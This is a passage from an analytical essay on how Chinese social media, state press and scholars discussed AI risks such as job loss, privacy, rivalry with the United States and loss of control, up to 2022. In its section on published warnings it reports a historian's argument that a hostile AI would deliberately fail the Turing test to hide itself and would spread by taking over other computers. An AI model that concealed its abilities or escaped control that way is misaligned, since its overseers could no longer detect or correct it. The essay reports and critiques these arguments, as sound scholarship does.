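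Alternatively, the figure for humanity may be a misprint. Humanity would need a share between about 44% and 55% to come first, with employment second and all nine shares adding up to 100%. A lost digit could explain the error, since 49.1% falls within that range. With that figure, the eight categories would total 93.6%, close to the WeChat total, and the emphasis on the future of humanity would make sense.

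The main objection is that Mao and Shi‑Kupfer give the two humanity figures side by side without comment, although 49% against 10% would be the most striking contrast in the table. The Zhihu total may also include something other than concerns, in which case the shares need not add up to 100%. A misprint still seems the most likely explanation, but that is a guess. Mao and Shi‑Kupfer offer their data on request, so another researcher could settle the matter quickly.

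If the humanity category's share is 9.1%, extinction was less frequent than job loss on Zhihu even if every post in the category was about extinction. If the share is 49.1%, extinction would overtake job loss if it made up more than about a quarter of the category. The common view would be wrong in that case, at least for threads about AI ethics, about the one platform in the study where members of the general public wrote most of the posts.

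### Science-fiction fears before 2018

Mao and Shi‑Kupfer also report that science-fiction-style fears of AI surpassing and threatening the human race were particularly common on Zhihu before 2018. Users often illustrated these fears with films and television series such as *The Matrix* and *Black Mirror*.

According to Sheehan, elite scientists became concerned only around 2020. On Zhihu, where most authors were anonymous or had no stated expertise, people were discussing the subject years earlier and seem to have discussed it less just as the experts became interested. An account based only on scientists and officials would miss this early discussion.

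Mao and Shi‑Kupfer give no yearly figures, so it is hard to tell what happened after 2017. The number of posts about machines taking over may have dropped, or it may have held steady while posts on other subjects multiplied. The timing would fit a burst of interest after the AlphaGo matches that later faded, or displacement by more practical worries, but the study provides no way to distinguish between the two. The dates are also approximate. Zhihu did not show when a question was asked, so Mao and Shi‑Kupfer used the date of an answer, and some discussions may be older than their recorded dates.

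### The gap in 2021 and 2022

Mao and Shi‑Kupfer's collection ends in December 2020, and ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022. Four studies cover some of the time in between, but none counts existential risk separately.

The largest official source is the *People's Daily* website. Zhu and Zhong (2024), in *Changes in Government Attention to AI Topics*, collected about 16,343 articles from March 2021 to February 2024 and compared those from before December 2022 with the later ones. In the first 21 months, the articles were mostly about applying and developing AI in various fields, and their attitude was promotional. In the next 15 months, they increasingly discussed potential risks.

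The first half of this result suggests that little had changed at *People's Daily* since 2018. The second half is harder to interpret, because "potential risks" could mean fraud, fake videos or job losses as easily as loss of control. Zhu and Zhong also compare two blocks of time, so their result doesn't show whether the change came within weeks of ChatGPT's release or months later, perhaps after officials had agreed on a position. They treat the articles as a measure of government attention, which is sensible for a party outlet.

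Xinhua, the state news agency, published critical material in the same two years, though on a narrower subject. Shi and Pei (2023), in *A Study on Media Coverage of Algorithms under Framing Theory*, examined 164 Xinhua reports from 2021 and 2022 with the word "algorithm" in the title. The largest theme was government regulation, with 60 reports (37%), followed by applications, with 48 (29%). They classed 45% of the reports as positive, 39% as neutral and 16% as negative. The problems covered were with everyday apps: recommendations that keep users among people who agree with them, prices that vary with a customer's data, and software that drives delivery workers too hard.

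So state media did report harms from AI before ChatGPT, at least when regulators were acting against them. But Shi and Pei's study is small and contains minor errors, such as giving 122 of the 164 reports as 64% instead of 74%. A bigger limitation is the search word, "algorithm". In these reports it mostly meant the software inside shopping, news and delivery apps, so superintelligence was unlikely to come up.

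*Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) analysed about a million Weibo and Twitter posts from 2017 to 2023, but only posts about assistants and companions that people can talk to, such as Siri and Xiaoice. Chinese users generally expressed positive emotions and tended to treat the products as entertainment. The study measured how warm and competent people found the products and whether their emotions were positive or negative, so it would not show whether someone who enjoyed using a talking speaker also feared superintelligence.

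The most promising source for ordinary opinion is *What does the public think about artificial intelligence?* (2024), a paper on the website of Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance. The researchers collected 114,393 comments about AI from Chinese social platforms, 40,618 of them posted before ChatGPT's release. They used LDA to find topics and also coded comments by hand, which is more likely to uncover small themes than using LDA alone.

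They found that ChatGPT increased both enthusiasm and fear, and drew attention to competition between countries. This is some evidence against the idea that subjects compete for a fixed amount of attention to AI, although a comparison of two periods cannot show whether one subject affected another. The finding also implies that fear and national rivalry were both less prominent before ChatGPT. Many of the comments were abstract and grandiose, and a researcher classifying them would struggle to decide whether a remark about the end of an era refers to extinction, unemployment or something less specific.

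Researchers had far more material to count after ChatGPT. In *Affective counterpublics under constraint*, Zhang (2025) analysed 20,037 Weibo posts on AI ethics from 18 months (August 2023 to January 2025), about 26 times as many as Mao and Shi‑Kupfer kept from six years on WeChat and Zhihu. Researchers could still repeat the earlier study for 2021 and 2022, with separate categories for extinction, loss of control and the loss of human warmth, but only with posts that are still online.

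## Job loss, privacy and rivalry with the United States as subjects of discussion

The text studies show roughly how often people raised job loss and privacy, but they show much less about what provoked people to speak or what they argued. The best evidence on those questions comes from a series of controversies between about 2015 and 2021. Job loss and privacy both worried people outside government and industry, although factory workers, who were among the most exposed to robots, said less about unemployment than one might expect. The people who discussed rivalry with the United States were mainly officials, investors and military planners.

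### "Replace people with machines"

The first big Chinese argument about machines and jobs was about factory robots. "Replace people with machines" (机器换人, *jiqi huanren*) was a government slogan, which *Little to Lose* (Wu and Sun, 2025) traces to official publications from 2012. From 2014, local governments refunded factories 10 to 30% of the price of qualifying equipment. *US$154 billion rise of the robots planned for Pearl River Delta manufacturing* (He) reported that the southern province of Guangdong would spend 943 billion yuan on replacing labour within three years.

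Officials justified the policy by citing a shortage of workers. Robohub's *Video describes accelerating robot deployment in China* (2015) summarises an interview with an official in Shunde, a manufacturing centre in Guangdong. He said that migrants made up half of the local population and that their number could not keep growing, and he pointed to the effect of the one-child policy on births.

Much of the press was enthusiastic about factory robots at first. The sociologist Huang Yu, who did fieldwork in Guangdong's factories from late 2015, follows the coverage in *Robot Threat or Robot Dividend?* A widely shared story in 2015 described a "workerless factory" in Dongguan where a single robot could supposedly replace up to eight people. Another, in 2016, reported that the electronics manufacturer Foxconn had cut 60,000 jobs at its Kunshan plant, more than half the workforce. A few reporters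 were critical. In a Beijing newspaper, Xing Lijian argued that local governments gained when displaced migrants left town, because they no longer had to pay for the migrants' schooling, healthcare and housing and did not have to retrain them.

As more articles warned of mass unemployment, the prevailing message changed from robots replacing workers to robots creating jobs. Journalists pointed out that cars had created more jobs than were lost with the horse-drawn carriage, and cited an industry estimate of 3.6 new jobs per robot. The optimism increased after the 2017 plan. Huang's account is based on selected articles, not a count, but it suggests that optimistic stories about jobs displaced worrying ones.

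She was not convinced by the optimistic ones. In four factories with figures from before and after automation, the production-line workforce had fallen by 67 to 85%. Dongguan's subsidies had eliminated 190,000 jobs by early 2017, although the city's estimated labour shortage in 2015 was only 100,000. However, Foxconn's robots in Kunshan broke down so often that the company never used them widely on the assembly line.

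### What factory workers said

Wu and Sun interviewed managers and workers from 76 companies in Guangdong and surveyed more than 2,400 production workers. They published in 2025, but the fieldwork seems to date from around 2018, judging by the wages people quoted. The interviewers began by explaining that they wanted to know how automation had affected work, employment and labour relations, but workers still did not mention pay cuts or unemployment unless asked directly. They talked about heavy lifting, injuries and the air conditioning that came with the new machines.

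In the survey, 47% of workers thought their own job could be automated within five to ten years, so many saw the possibility but did not raise it as a worry unprompted. Wu and Sun found that migrants from other parts of China worried less than locals. Their jobs had few benefits and were easy to replace with other work, and many had land at home to return to. Nearly 90% of the companies reported a labour shortage, and only 2% of workers said they had been laid off or moved to another post because of technology in the past two years.

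Wu and Sun's evidence is limited because they did not interview anyone who had already lost a job, and a government bureau distributed the questionnaires. They argue that the bureau would have wanted to exaggerate the harm, if anything. Job losses may have been larger elsewhere. A Sixth Tone article by a researcher who went undercover in two Guangdong factories in 2018 cites media reports that Zhejiang province had lost 2 million workers in two years. The head of a robotics company went too far when he claimed, in DigiChina's *Human Resources Both Drive and Limit China's Push for Automation*, that nobody in China feared unemployment from industrial robots.

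Jobs do not seem to have been a priority for policy specialists either. When Sheehan informally polled about a dozen of them in 2024, they ranked jobs sixth of seven AI concerns. In 2026 they ranked jobs second. That August, *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (Chan and Fu, 2026) described a Beijing programmer who had lost his job along with about 160 colleagues.

A robot that welds car doors can take someone's job without being intelligent, and the controversy over factory robots had little to do with machines escaping human control. The two subjects could have competed for space in a newspaper, but they would probably have appeared in different sections.

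### Who owns the machines

The Zhihu posts that Mao and Shi‑Kupfer read commonly treated job loss as inevitable. Users disagreed about how many new jobs would appear, and about whether people should want to work for wages at all. In 2020 one user accepted that robots would raise productivity, but asked whether the incomes of the people they replaced would also rise. Another expected a few powerful owners to use AI to exploit everyone else.

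Marxist theory came up frequently. In 2019 a user argued, roughly, that if machines replace workers, the workers can no longer afford what the machines make. Capitalists depend on those customers, the user reasoned, so they will hold AI at a level that is neither too high nor too low. If society owned the machines in common, the argument went, nobody would need to hold AI back, production could meet everyone's needs, and people would work only because they wanted to.

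This argument about unemployment, posted on Zhihu, assumes AI that can do nearly all human work, as warnings about loss of control often do. But the user also assumed that whoever owned AI could set its level at will. The post even suggested that AI might run the new economy directly, as an alternative to an elected management. It presented this as part of a good outcome, though people who worry about loss of control fear something very similar.

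The advice on Zhihu also suggests that most users expected people to stay in control of AI. Users most often recommended adapting. One quoted Sun Tzu's *The Art of War* on knowing your enemy, then suggested learning some programming. That skill might help someone keep a job, but it would hardly help against a system nobody can stop. The unemployment posts are therefore evidence that people took very capable AI seriously, but only weak evidence that they thought it could become uncontrollable.

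### Riders and algorithms

In 2020 the Chinese magazine *People* (人物) investigated food delivery riders who risked their lives to meet deadlines set by an app and were fined if they missed them. Its description of them as "trapped in the system" became a common metaphor. Sixth Tone describes the article as one of 23 influential investigations of AI that appeared on WeChat between 2019 and 2023. The reporter was looking into the riders' high accident rate and had not planned to write about AI, but the accidents led her to the algorithms. After the article spread, two large companies promised to adjust their apps and improve conditions.

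Of the controversies about work, this one sounds most like loss of control. Riders could not argue with the app or switch it off, but the companies could change it or switch it off, and their promises to change it show that they knew this. Some of the other investigations came closer to describing loss of control, since they covered addictive recommendation systems that the engineers barely understood when they released them. But the complaint was still that companies used these systems for profit, and the companies could still withdraw them.

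Laskai's *Arguing with Robots* describes a similar complaint from the Communist Party. In September 2017, two months after the 2017 plan, the party newspaper *People's Daily* attacked the news app Toutiao in an op-ed whose headline said that algorithms must not be allowed to decide content. The newspaper argued that Toutiao's software chose articles only by whether they would attract attention, and that the remedy was a good human editor. A month earlier, censors had removed two chatbots that had picked up hostile views of the party from their users.

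The party's newspaper objected to machines making decisions that belonged to people. But it had only a narrow group of people in mind, and the danger was vulgar or politically unwelcome news. The op-ed was the first in a series that was probably too short for topic modelling to detect.

### Privacy

The controversies over privacy are the clearest cases of people outside government objecting to a use of AI and getting some response. According to Mao and Shi‑Kupfer, one of the earliest was in 2018, when the AI company Megvii posted a video on Weibo demonstrating a system that monitored pupils' faces and emotions. Many people criticised it online. The Ministry of Education later issued guidance on educational apps and said it intended to regulate AI in schools. The guidance covered educational apps in general, so the video may have been only one of the reasons for it. Megvii came up again in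 2020, when a journalism student interviewed two of its young researchers about AI ethics for a popular video blog, and an article praising the conversation circulated widely on WeChat.

In late August 2019, ZAO, an app that put the user's face on an actor in a film clip, became one of the most downloaded apps in China within days. Users noticed that its terms gave the company sweeping and permanent rights over their images, and the company rewrote the terms after an outcry. Mao and Shi‑Kupfer list face-swapping apps among the subjects that received a lot of media coverage on WeChat.

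That autumn Guo Bing, a legal scholar, sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou. He had bought an annual pass that used his fingerprint, and the park then told pass holders to register their faces instead. In November 2020 a court ordered the park to compensate him and delete his facial data. The case reached a large audience partly because its facts were ordinary and easy to understand.

The Personal Information Protection Law followed in August 2021. Mao and Shi‑Kupfer connect the law, and the investigations into how Alibaba and Tencent handled users' data, to concerns people had expressed online. They also note that none of this limited the government's own use of AI. The successful complaints were about companies and a zoo, which suggests that people could complain effectively about organizations like these. They may still have objected to police cameras.

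Some people did not think privacy was worth fighting for. Liu Yibo, a scholar of social governance, predicted a "post-privacy era" in which privacy would survive only as a concept. Zhihu users rarely raised the subject in threads about AI ethics. Still, an online backlash, a rewritten contract and a lawsuit are better evidence of public concern than a survey sponsored by a technology company, because people acted without being prompted by a researcher.

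Privacy has much less in common with loss of control than unemployment does. In all three privacy controversies, the system did what its owner wanted, and people objected to what the owner wanted. The remedies were to delete some data, change a contract or pass a law, none of which requires an opinion about whether machines will surpass human intelligence. Of job loss, privacy and rivalry with the United States, privacy is the most likely to have simply competed with loss of control for attention, but the controversies contain no sign that writers dropped the subject of runaway AI to take up face recognition.

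### Was AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment"?

The best-known claim about AI and national rivalry in China comes from the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment" in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. When the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many Americans feared they had fallen behind, and the government created NASA and began the space race. The comparison predates Lee's book, and Axios (2017) credits it to the *New York Times*.

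The comparison with Sputnik implies that AlphaGo frightened the Chinese public about American technology and that it mobilised the state and industry. Lee's wording supports the second claim better than the first. In an extract that Asia Society published from his book, he writes that the excitement "didn't quite rival" the American reaction to Sputnik. The passage, as quoted in de Seta's *CHINA.AI* (2020), goes on to describe the fire that AlphaGo lit under the Chinese *technology community*. Newsweek (2019) likewise describes the effect on Lee's colleagues in that community.

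Even the date of the Sputnik moment is uncertain. Lee describes an overnight "fever" after the match against Lee Sedol in March 2016, whereas the review in the Star Tribune puts the moment on 27 May 2017, the day of Ke Jie's final defeat. Lee also says that more than 280 million Chinese viewers watched the 2016 match, while *China blocks online broadcast of computer go match* (Mcdonald, 2017) gives Google's figure of 60 million people watching online. Television viewers might explain part of the gap, but Lee's number should be treated with some caution.

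Most people in China could not watch Ke Jie's match live because the authorities blocked it, whereas Americans could see Sputnik in the night sky and hear its signals on the radio. After the first game, Mcdonald found no television coverage and only brief press reports, none of which mentioned Google. According to de Seta, the ban also covered live text commentary, though some fans got around it or replayed the moves on their own boards.

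The subject did get through. Two weeks later Wu Guangqiang, a columnist in Shenzhen, recalled that the Chinese media had been "abuzz" about the match. What people discussed, however, does not sound much like Sputnik:

- Caixin's *Language Brouhaha Overshadows Champ’s Loss to Machine at Game of Go* (2017) reports that national pride soon took over the discussion, but the quarrel was about a Chinese journalist who had questioned Ke Jie in English. Her employer, the state broadcaster's English channel, apologised, and thousands of people commented on manners and language.
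- Wu (2017), in *Don’t cry, Ke Jie*, describes people falling into "confusion and despair" because a machine had surpassed them. He thought they should be grateful to AlphaGo and learn from it.
- The World of Chinese (2017) records a joke among fans that Ke's only chance was to unplug the machine.

Neither Caixin nor Wu mentions China falling behind the United States. Both wrote in English, partly for foreign readers, and a few articles are not a representative sample. But if the match had set off a national panic about American technology, a column about the country's reaction would probably have mentioned it. Wu wrote about people against machines, and Ke said that AlphaGo had been quite human the year before and was now like a "god of Go". These reactions are closer to the science-fiction fears common on Zhihu before 2018 than to talk of national rivalry.

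AlphaGo could also inspire hope. Mao and Shi‑Kupfer cite a 2017 WeChat essay with AlphaGo in its title as an example of the belief that a new civilisation would replace the older, inferior one. The essay's author apparently welcomed that prospect after seeing a machine beat the best human players.

Lee's claim is more convincing for companies and the state. Within weeks of Lee Sedol's defeat, a Chinese team was planning to challenge AlphaGo, according to Fortune's *This Chinese AI Team Is Taking on Google’s AlphaGo* (2016). Tencent opened an AI laboratory in 2016, and its Go program beat Ke Jie in January 2018. In *AlphaGo and Beyond* (2017), Kania connected the matches with the Chinese military's interest in "intelligentized" warfare. The 2017 plan appeared less than two months after Ke's defeat by AlphaGo.

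China's push into AI predated AlphaGo, though. Baidu had set up an AI research laboratory in 2014, and officials had probably been working on the 2017 plan before Ke's match. Lee also had a commercial interest in the excitement, since his investment firm had invested in more than 300 companies. Meng (2023), in *This is China's Sputnik moment*, studied policy documents and news reports, did fieldwork in two Chinese cities, and found that the language of international investors and the developmental state had converged. That fits the view of the "Sputnik moment" as a story told mainly by people who built, funded or planned for AI.

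### Catching up and racing

Much of what outsiders call race talk could equally be talk of catching up. A country that is catching up wants the technology the leader already has and can succeed even if the leader stays ahead, whereas a racing country thinks it will lose something important if its rival gets there first. The 2017 plan included both aims, with China drawing level with the leaders by 2020 and taking the lead by 2030.

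Before the American trade restrictions, "catching up" often describes Chinese discussion of the United States better than "rivalry". De Seta sees Chinese AI policy as alternating between vague commitments and attempts to keep pace with technologies whose future was unclear. Of the WeChat articles on AI ethics that Mao and Shi‑Kupfer read, 59% cited American sources, and about half of these also cited European ones. The articles drew on the United States for ideas and for cautionary examples, such as Amazon's recruitment software, which favoured men. Officials sometimes had reasons to play down rivalry. One told Wu and Sun that the industrial programme "Made in China 2025" had attracted too much hostile attention abroad, so officials now preferred the phrase "intelligent manufacturing".

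The difference affects how people respond to warnings. In a race, any delay may let the other side win, which gives people a strong reason to dismiss a warning that would slow development, even if it might be true. American companies used this argument early on. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 Senate testimony that restricting face recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

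A country that is catching up in AI has less reason to dismiss warnings, because it can let the leading country run into the problems first. It may still ignore them because it thinks its own systems are too primitive to be dangerous. But China's effort to catch up helped bring the idea of uncontrollable AI into Chinese discussion, because the Chinese writers who studied American and European work on AI cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as well as corporate principles.

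American restrictions made the relationship more like a race. In 2019 the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist, then added AI companies including Megvii, SenseTime and iFlytek. In October 2022 it restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. China could no longer buy technology it needed from the United States and so had good reason to see it as an opponent, which helps explain the growing pessimism that CSIS found among Chinese authors.

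The wider public's view of the rivalry with the United States before ChatGPT is harder to establish. The chip restrictions came less than two months before ChatGPT's release. The blacklist came early enough to be covered in Mao and Shi‑Kupfer's collection, but national rivalry is not among the eight concerns they discuss, and Zhihu users hardly mentioned military uses of AI. This is weak evidence of indifference, because a search for "AI ethics" would miss most articles about trade sanctions. However, there is no counterpart to the Megvii backlash or the discussion of delivery riders, which ordinary people drove themselves.

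## Warnings about loss of control that were published in China

Chinese newspapers and journals were printing warnings about uncontrollable AI by 2015, a year before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Some were translated from abroad, and others were written by Chinese philosophers, a historian of science and a legal scholar. Engineers and computer scientists usually replied that existing AI was only a tool and that strong AI was a long way off.

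### Foreign warnings in Chinese

In January 2015 the American blogger Tim Urban published a long essay on the road to superintelligence. It compared the birth of a superintelligence to the arrival of an all-powerful god, and asked whether the god would be kind. A Chinese translation followed in February and spread widely on WeChat, according to *奇点理论* ("Singularity Theory") by William Yang Wang (2015), then a doctoral student in AI at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. Wang wrote that many readers wondered if people could now do nothing but wait to die.

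The columnist's report that the essay had spread is more believable because he thought it was nonsense and did not want to promote it. However, he gave no figures, and because he was rebutting the essay, he had some reason to make it sound important.

Stephen Hawking addressed a technology conference in Beijing by video in April 2017. *霍金最新演讲* (2017), on a Chinese popular-science site, contains the full text and his answers to eight questions from Chinese scientists, investors and internet users. He said powerful AI would be "either the best thing, or the worst, ever to happen to humanity".

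Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had a more scholarly audience. Mao and Shi‑Kupfer list it among the works that WeChat authors cited often, along with *Homo Deus* by the historian Yuval Harari. Zhihu users seldom cited foreign books. The WeChat citations show that people who wrote about AI ethics knew Bostrom's argument, but not how many of them accepted it.

### Jiang Xiaoyuan and the tiger

The most persistent Chinese critic was Jiang Xiaoyuan, a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who called AI and bioengineering the two most dangerous things people were doing. Liu Liyuan (2015), in *智能机器人会超越人类吗* ("Will Intelligent Robots Surpass Humans?"), reported his views in the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* (文汇报) that April. *Science & Technology Review* (科技导报), a science journal, reprinted the article later in the year. In that article and a public debate in 2017, Jiang argued roughly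 as follows:

1. No theorem proves that a creation cannot surpass its creator. Children are often cleverer than their parents.
2. Moving from weak to strong AI may take decades, but the forecasts he cited for the next step, from strong AI to superintelligence, ranged from two to 30 years. Loss of control (he used the word *shikong*) would begin at the strong stage and be complete at the second.
3. Nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come, and people may not recognise it when it does. Machines that meant to rebel would agree to fail the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation, so as not to alarm anyone.
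4. The size of a robot's body limits the computer inside it. A system on the internet has no such limit, because it can take over other computers and order the parts for any equipment it needs.
5. By the time the signs are obvious it may be too late. People should therefore decide whether to raise a tiger before they have one, instead of telling themselves that it is still small.

Jiang's argument has a gap between the third and fourth steps. He explained how a hostile machine might hide and spread, but gave little reason why it would be hostile. His suggestion that feelings might appear once a system became complex enough was a guess. He admitted that he had no example of the development he feared most, a program that writes its own rules for learning. His evidence was a board-game program on his computer that usually beat him until he found an opening from the Ming dynasty that its database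 lacked. His win rate then rose from below 20% to 70%, and the program never adapted.

In July 2017, the same month as the 2017 plan, Jiang debated the subject with the computer scientist Wei Hui, the brain researcher Lin Longnian and the sociologist Yu Hai in front of more than 300 people. *Wenhui Bao* published a record of the debate, *人工智能：边原创冲刺边伦理“刹车”* (2017). The title calls for original research with an ethical brake.

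Jiang began with unemployment. He said AI experts reassure the public that new technology creates new jobs, then predict that machines could do more than 90% of all jobs. He asked whether the 90% included the new ones. He thought mass unemployment would make society irreversibly unstable, and that AI might eventually even destroy humanity. Lin answered that this was not certain, and gave a 50% chance that people would wipe out the machines and a 50% chance that the machines would wipe out people. Jiang asked why anyone should build them at those odds. Lin replied that American and British scientists would continue anyway, and that if China stopped, it would be as weak as it had been a century earlier, or be destroyed.

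In this exchange, worry about jobs led to a warning about extinction, and rivalry with other countries was the reason for setting the warning aside. One debate cannot show that this pattern was typical, but if it was, job loss and rivalry had opposite effects on discussion of existential risk and should not be counted together as "competing concerns". The argument about foreign competition affected Jiang, who conceded that others would build AI if China didn't. He classed AI as a controversial technology that China now had to develop, and compared military AI to the atomic bomb.

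Wei admitted that researchers poorly understood the harms and would continue while the risks were small or manageable. But he said they should stop before reproducing human consciousness, just as the law restricts cloning. Lin expected governments to spend heavily on reproducing it. The limit is also poorly suited to preventing loss of control, since a system could resist correction without being conscious.

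An engineer in the audience asked about a talk in Beijing two days before the debate, in which Harari had predicted the gradual end of organic humans. In the answer printed by 文汇报 (2017), Yu said that Harari's prediction required machines to have consciousness, not just intelligence, and that he trusted future generations not to let their own creation destroy them.

### Feng Xiang's "rational robots"

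The legal scholar Feng Xiang offered an explanation of where hostile aims might come from. In *冯象：人工智能让我们害怕什么？* (2019) ("What About AI Frightens Us?"), also in *Wenhui Bao*, a student asked him whether a driverless car has the right to decide who dies in an accident. The student mentioned the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose first law of robotics forbids robots to harm people. Feng's answer had four steps:

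1. Asimov's laws assume that people are masters and robots are slaves. Machines that surpass people in many fields might not accept this.
2. Machines have obeyed people so far, but humanity has no single set of interests, so different people will train machines to have different values.
3. The first principle of capitalist society is self-interest.
4. Machines that learn this principle will pursue their own interests and become the "rational" actors of economic theory. That would be the beginning of humanity's destruction.

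Feng argues that the danger depends on training, so he does not need to assume that machines have consciousness or spontaneous feelings. The last step of his argument is doubtful, because a machine that a company trains to make money is pursuing the company's interests, and Feng would have to explain how it comes to have interests of its own. His argument also implies that a society with a different first principle might be safer. In the same session, a student questioned him about his view that AI could lead humanity to communism. A Chinese newspaper could evidently publish a warning about extinction in 2019, although in this case Feng blamed capitalism.

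### Philosophers on superintelligence

Other warnings were less direct. Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, separated near-term worries, including self-driving cars, from long-term risks such as superintelligence in a long 2018 essay. ChinAI devoted a whole issue, *The Bostrom of China*, to a translation of the essay.

In *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the Age of AI"), the Peking University philosopher Han Shuifa (2019) wrote that a superintelligence might dominate, enslave or even eliminate people. He argued against despair, and wanted people to keep improving their intellectual abilities and take charge of their own evolution. But he described the prevailing attitude to AI's future as helpless and defeatist, which suggests that at least some people in China were worried about it. This was only his impression, though, and authors sometimes exaggerate the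 popularity of a view they are about to attack.

The Beijing AI Principles of 2019, from the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, include a call to "optimize symbiosis" between humans and AI. Their leading author, Zeng Yi, told an interviewer that future AI might become self-conscious or a moral agent, and that people would have to change as well as machines. The symbiosis principle, however, is about living with very advanced AI and does not warn about loss of control.

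Few of these discussions were visible abroad. Noema's *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* reports that many Chinese philosophers were deeply concerned about the loss of human autonomy and free will, but that hardly any of their work had reached Western-language media. The common view of Chinese discussion of AI may partly reflect which works were translated.

### "Only a tool, and far off"

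The usual reply made two claims, one about existing systems and one about time. The first was that existing AI was only a tool. In *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点*, *Science & Technology Review* quoted Wang Feiyue of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who called AI a new kind of tool that people needed for complex problems. *“强人工智能”将如何改变世界* (2016) ("How 'Strong AI' Will Change the World") described AlphaGo as weak AI with only a tool's abilities. It argued that if such a machine did go out of control, the accident would resemble one at a dam or a nuclear plant. In *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？* ("AI: Ruling or Serving Humanity?"), Yuan Wei (2021) gave a Marxist version of this claim, arguing that AI's risks come from its use, which depends on how society organises production. Yuan and Feng both started from Marxist ideas, but only Feng concluded that the machines themselves could turn against people.

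The claim about time rested on the technology's failures. Deng Zhidong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, said in 2016 that AlphaGo's success came from data from tens of millions of games and was no evidence that AI would surpass human intelligence. William Yang Wang pointed to speech recognition that failed with children, old people and strong regional accents. To illustrate the state of machine translation, he used a picture whose English text was a server error message. He also quoted a colleague's advice to wait 20 minutes until the robots' batteries ran out. Liu noted that scientists did not yet understand the nervous system of a worm with 302 neurons, and quoted a doctoral student, Chen Zifu, who said that computers were still far from simulating a whole human brain.

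These were reasonable descriptions of AI at the time, but they don't refute Jiang. He also said that machines were far from surpassing people, but disagreed about what followed from this. People can wait to act on a danger that is decades away if they will see it coming, but the distance is less reassuring if the warning may come too late. Even Chen conceded that nobody could control what values an AI system might form from human knowledge.

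*Science & Technology Review* had also published a challenge to the claim that the danger was distant. *奇点降临* ("The Singularity Arrives"), published in 2016 after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, acknowledged that most scientists were optimistic and that people generally thought the singularity was far off. But it placed the decisive moment earlier, when a program can produce one more powerful than itself, and said that human intervention would no longer play the leading role after that. It claimed that deep learning had approached or already passed this point. This was an overstatement, because AlphaGo was getting better at Go but was not designing more powerful programs.

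The reply suggests another possible reason why extinction was a minor topic. Researchers who believed that strong AI was far off would have written little about losing control of it, even if nobody had been discussing jobs, privacy or the United States.

### How common the warnings were among scholars

The best count comes from Junhua Zhu (2022), in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, which reviewed 262 articles on AI ethics from leading Chinese journals in the social sciences and humanities. Threats to human agency were the third most discussed issue:

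| Issue | Count |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 99 |
| Equality | 95 |
| Threats to human agency | 88 |
| Responsibility | 58 |
| Security | 50 |
| Freedom | 49 |
| Autonomy | 42 |
| Unemployment | 41 |

Privacy came up most often, consistent with the common view, but threats to agency came up more than twice as often as unemployment. However, the agency category includes whether a person could marry an AI, whether AI should count as a moral agent, and what would happen if AI reached the singularity. Warnings about loss of control would have to make up nearly half of the category to match unemployment, and Zhu doesn't give their share. Not everyone who discussed advanced AI feared it. Some wanted to keep humans at the centre of ethics, while others drew on Confucianism, Buddhism and Taoism to argue for a less human-centred view.

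The dates of the articles are a more serious problem. Zhu searched for articles from 2011 to 2020, but of the 328 results, 289 were from 2020, 36 from 2019 and only three from earlier years. The review therefore contains almost no evidence from the years just after AlphaGo. The search term, "AI ethics", again favours articles on philosophical questions, and the database later added many more articles.

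Only seven of the 262 articles had an author from the hard sciences, and Jiang, Feng, Han and Zhao were not scientists. This helps to reconcile their warnings with Sheehan's later date for concern among elite scientists, since scholars in other fields had already been publishing warnings for years.

*Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics* (2025), Nan Jiang's master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, gives some further support. Jiang drew up a list of issues from earlier research before using a language model to classify 844 Chinese articles from 2015 to 2024. One issue, "uncontrollability", meaning behaviour beyond human understanding or control, came from a group of five Chinese publications, four of them from 2017 and 2018. It was not among the issues from European research, though Jiang warns that such differences rest on the close reading of a few texts. The category also includes systems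 that are unpredictable but not necessarily out of control. The thesis compares 2015–2019 with 2020–2024, so its second period mixes articles from before and after ChatGPT.

### Published, but how widely read?

Warnings about loss of control could be published in China between 2015 and 2019, in a major newspaper as well as in academic journals. It is much less certain that many people read them. The only firm audience figure is for the July 2017 debate, which just 300 people attended in a Shanghai hall. There are no readership figures for the *Wenhui Bao* articles, and the newspaper's total circulation would not show how many people read a full page of debate about brains and machines.

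Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI, had never heard of Zhao until a friend passed on the essay. A professor of political philosophy then told Ding that Zhao was very influential in China. He may have been, but his reputation came from a career in philosophy and is weak evidence of how many people read this essay.

Wang's remark suggests that the translation of Urban's essay is the warning most likely to have reached a mass audience. But it apparently produced questions and a rebuttal, whereas the 2020 article about delivery riders led two large companies to promise changes. The lack of a similar response is weak evidence that few people cared, because readers who feared a superintelligence in 2015 had no Chinese company to complain to.

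## How American coverage of the same years compares

Existential risk seems to have been a minor theme in Chinese writing about AI, but that alone does not show that the cause was specific to China. If Americans wrote about it just as rarely, Chinese censorship or industrial policy may explain little. Something the two countries shared, such as the modest abilities of AI at the time, could explain why the theme was rare in both.

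Suppose 1% of Chinese articles about AI discuss existential risk. If the American share is 10%, conditions in China are an obvious possible explanation for the gap. If the American share is 1.2%, there is almost no gap to explain. Similar shares could still have different causes, though. American editors might find the subject silly, while Chinese editors want to cover it and censors stop them. A similar American share therefore makes an explanation specific to China less necessary but doesn't rule it out.

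The United States is also not a neutral baseline. Many of the best-known warnings were in English, from people such as Bostrom, Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk, so one would expect American news to discuss them more than Chinese news did, even if nothing in China limited discussion of the subject.

### Four frames in American news

The largest count comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, started with 7.9 million English-language articles that 325 American sources published between 2012 and 2020. They found 125,567 that mentioned AI, then searched these for words associated with four frames:

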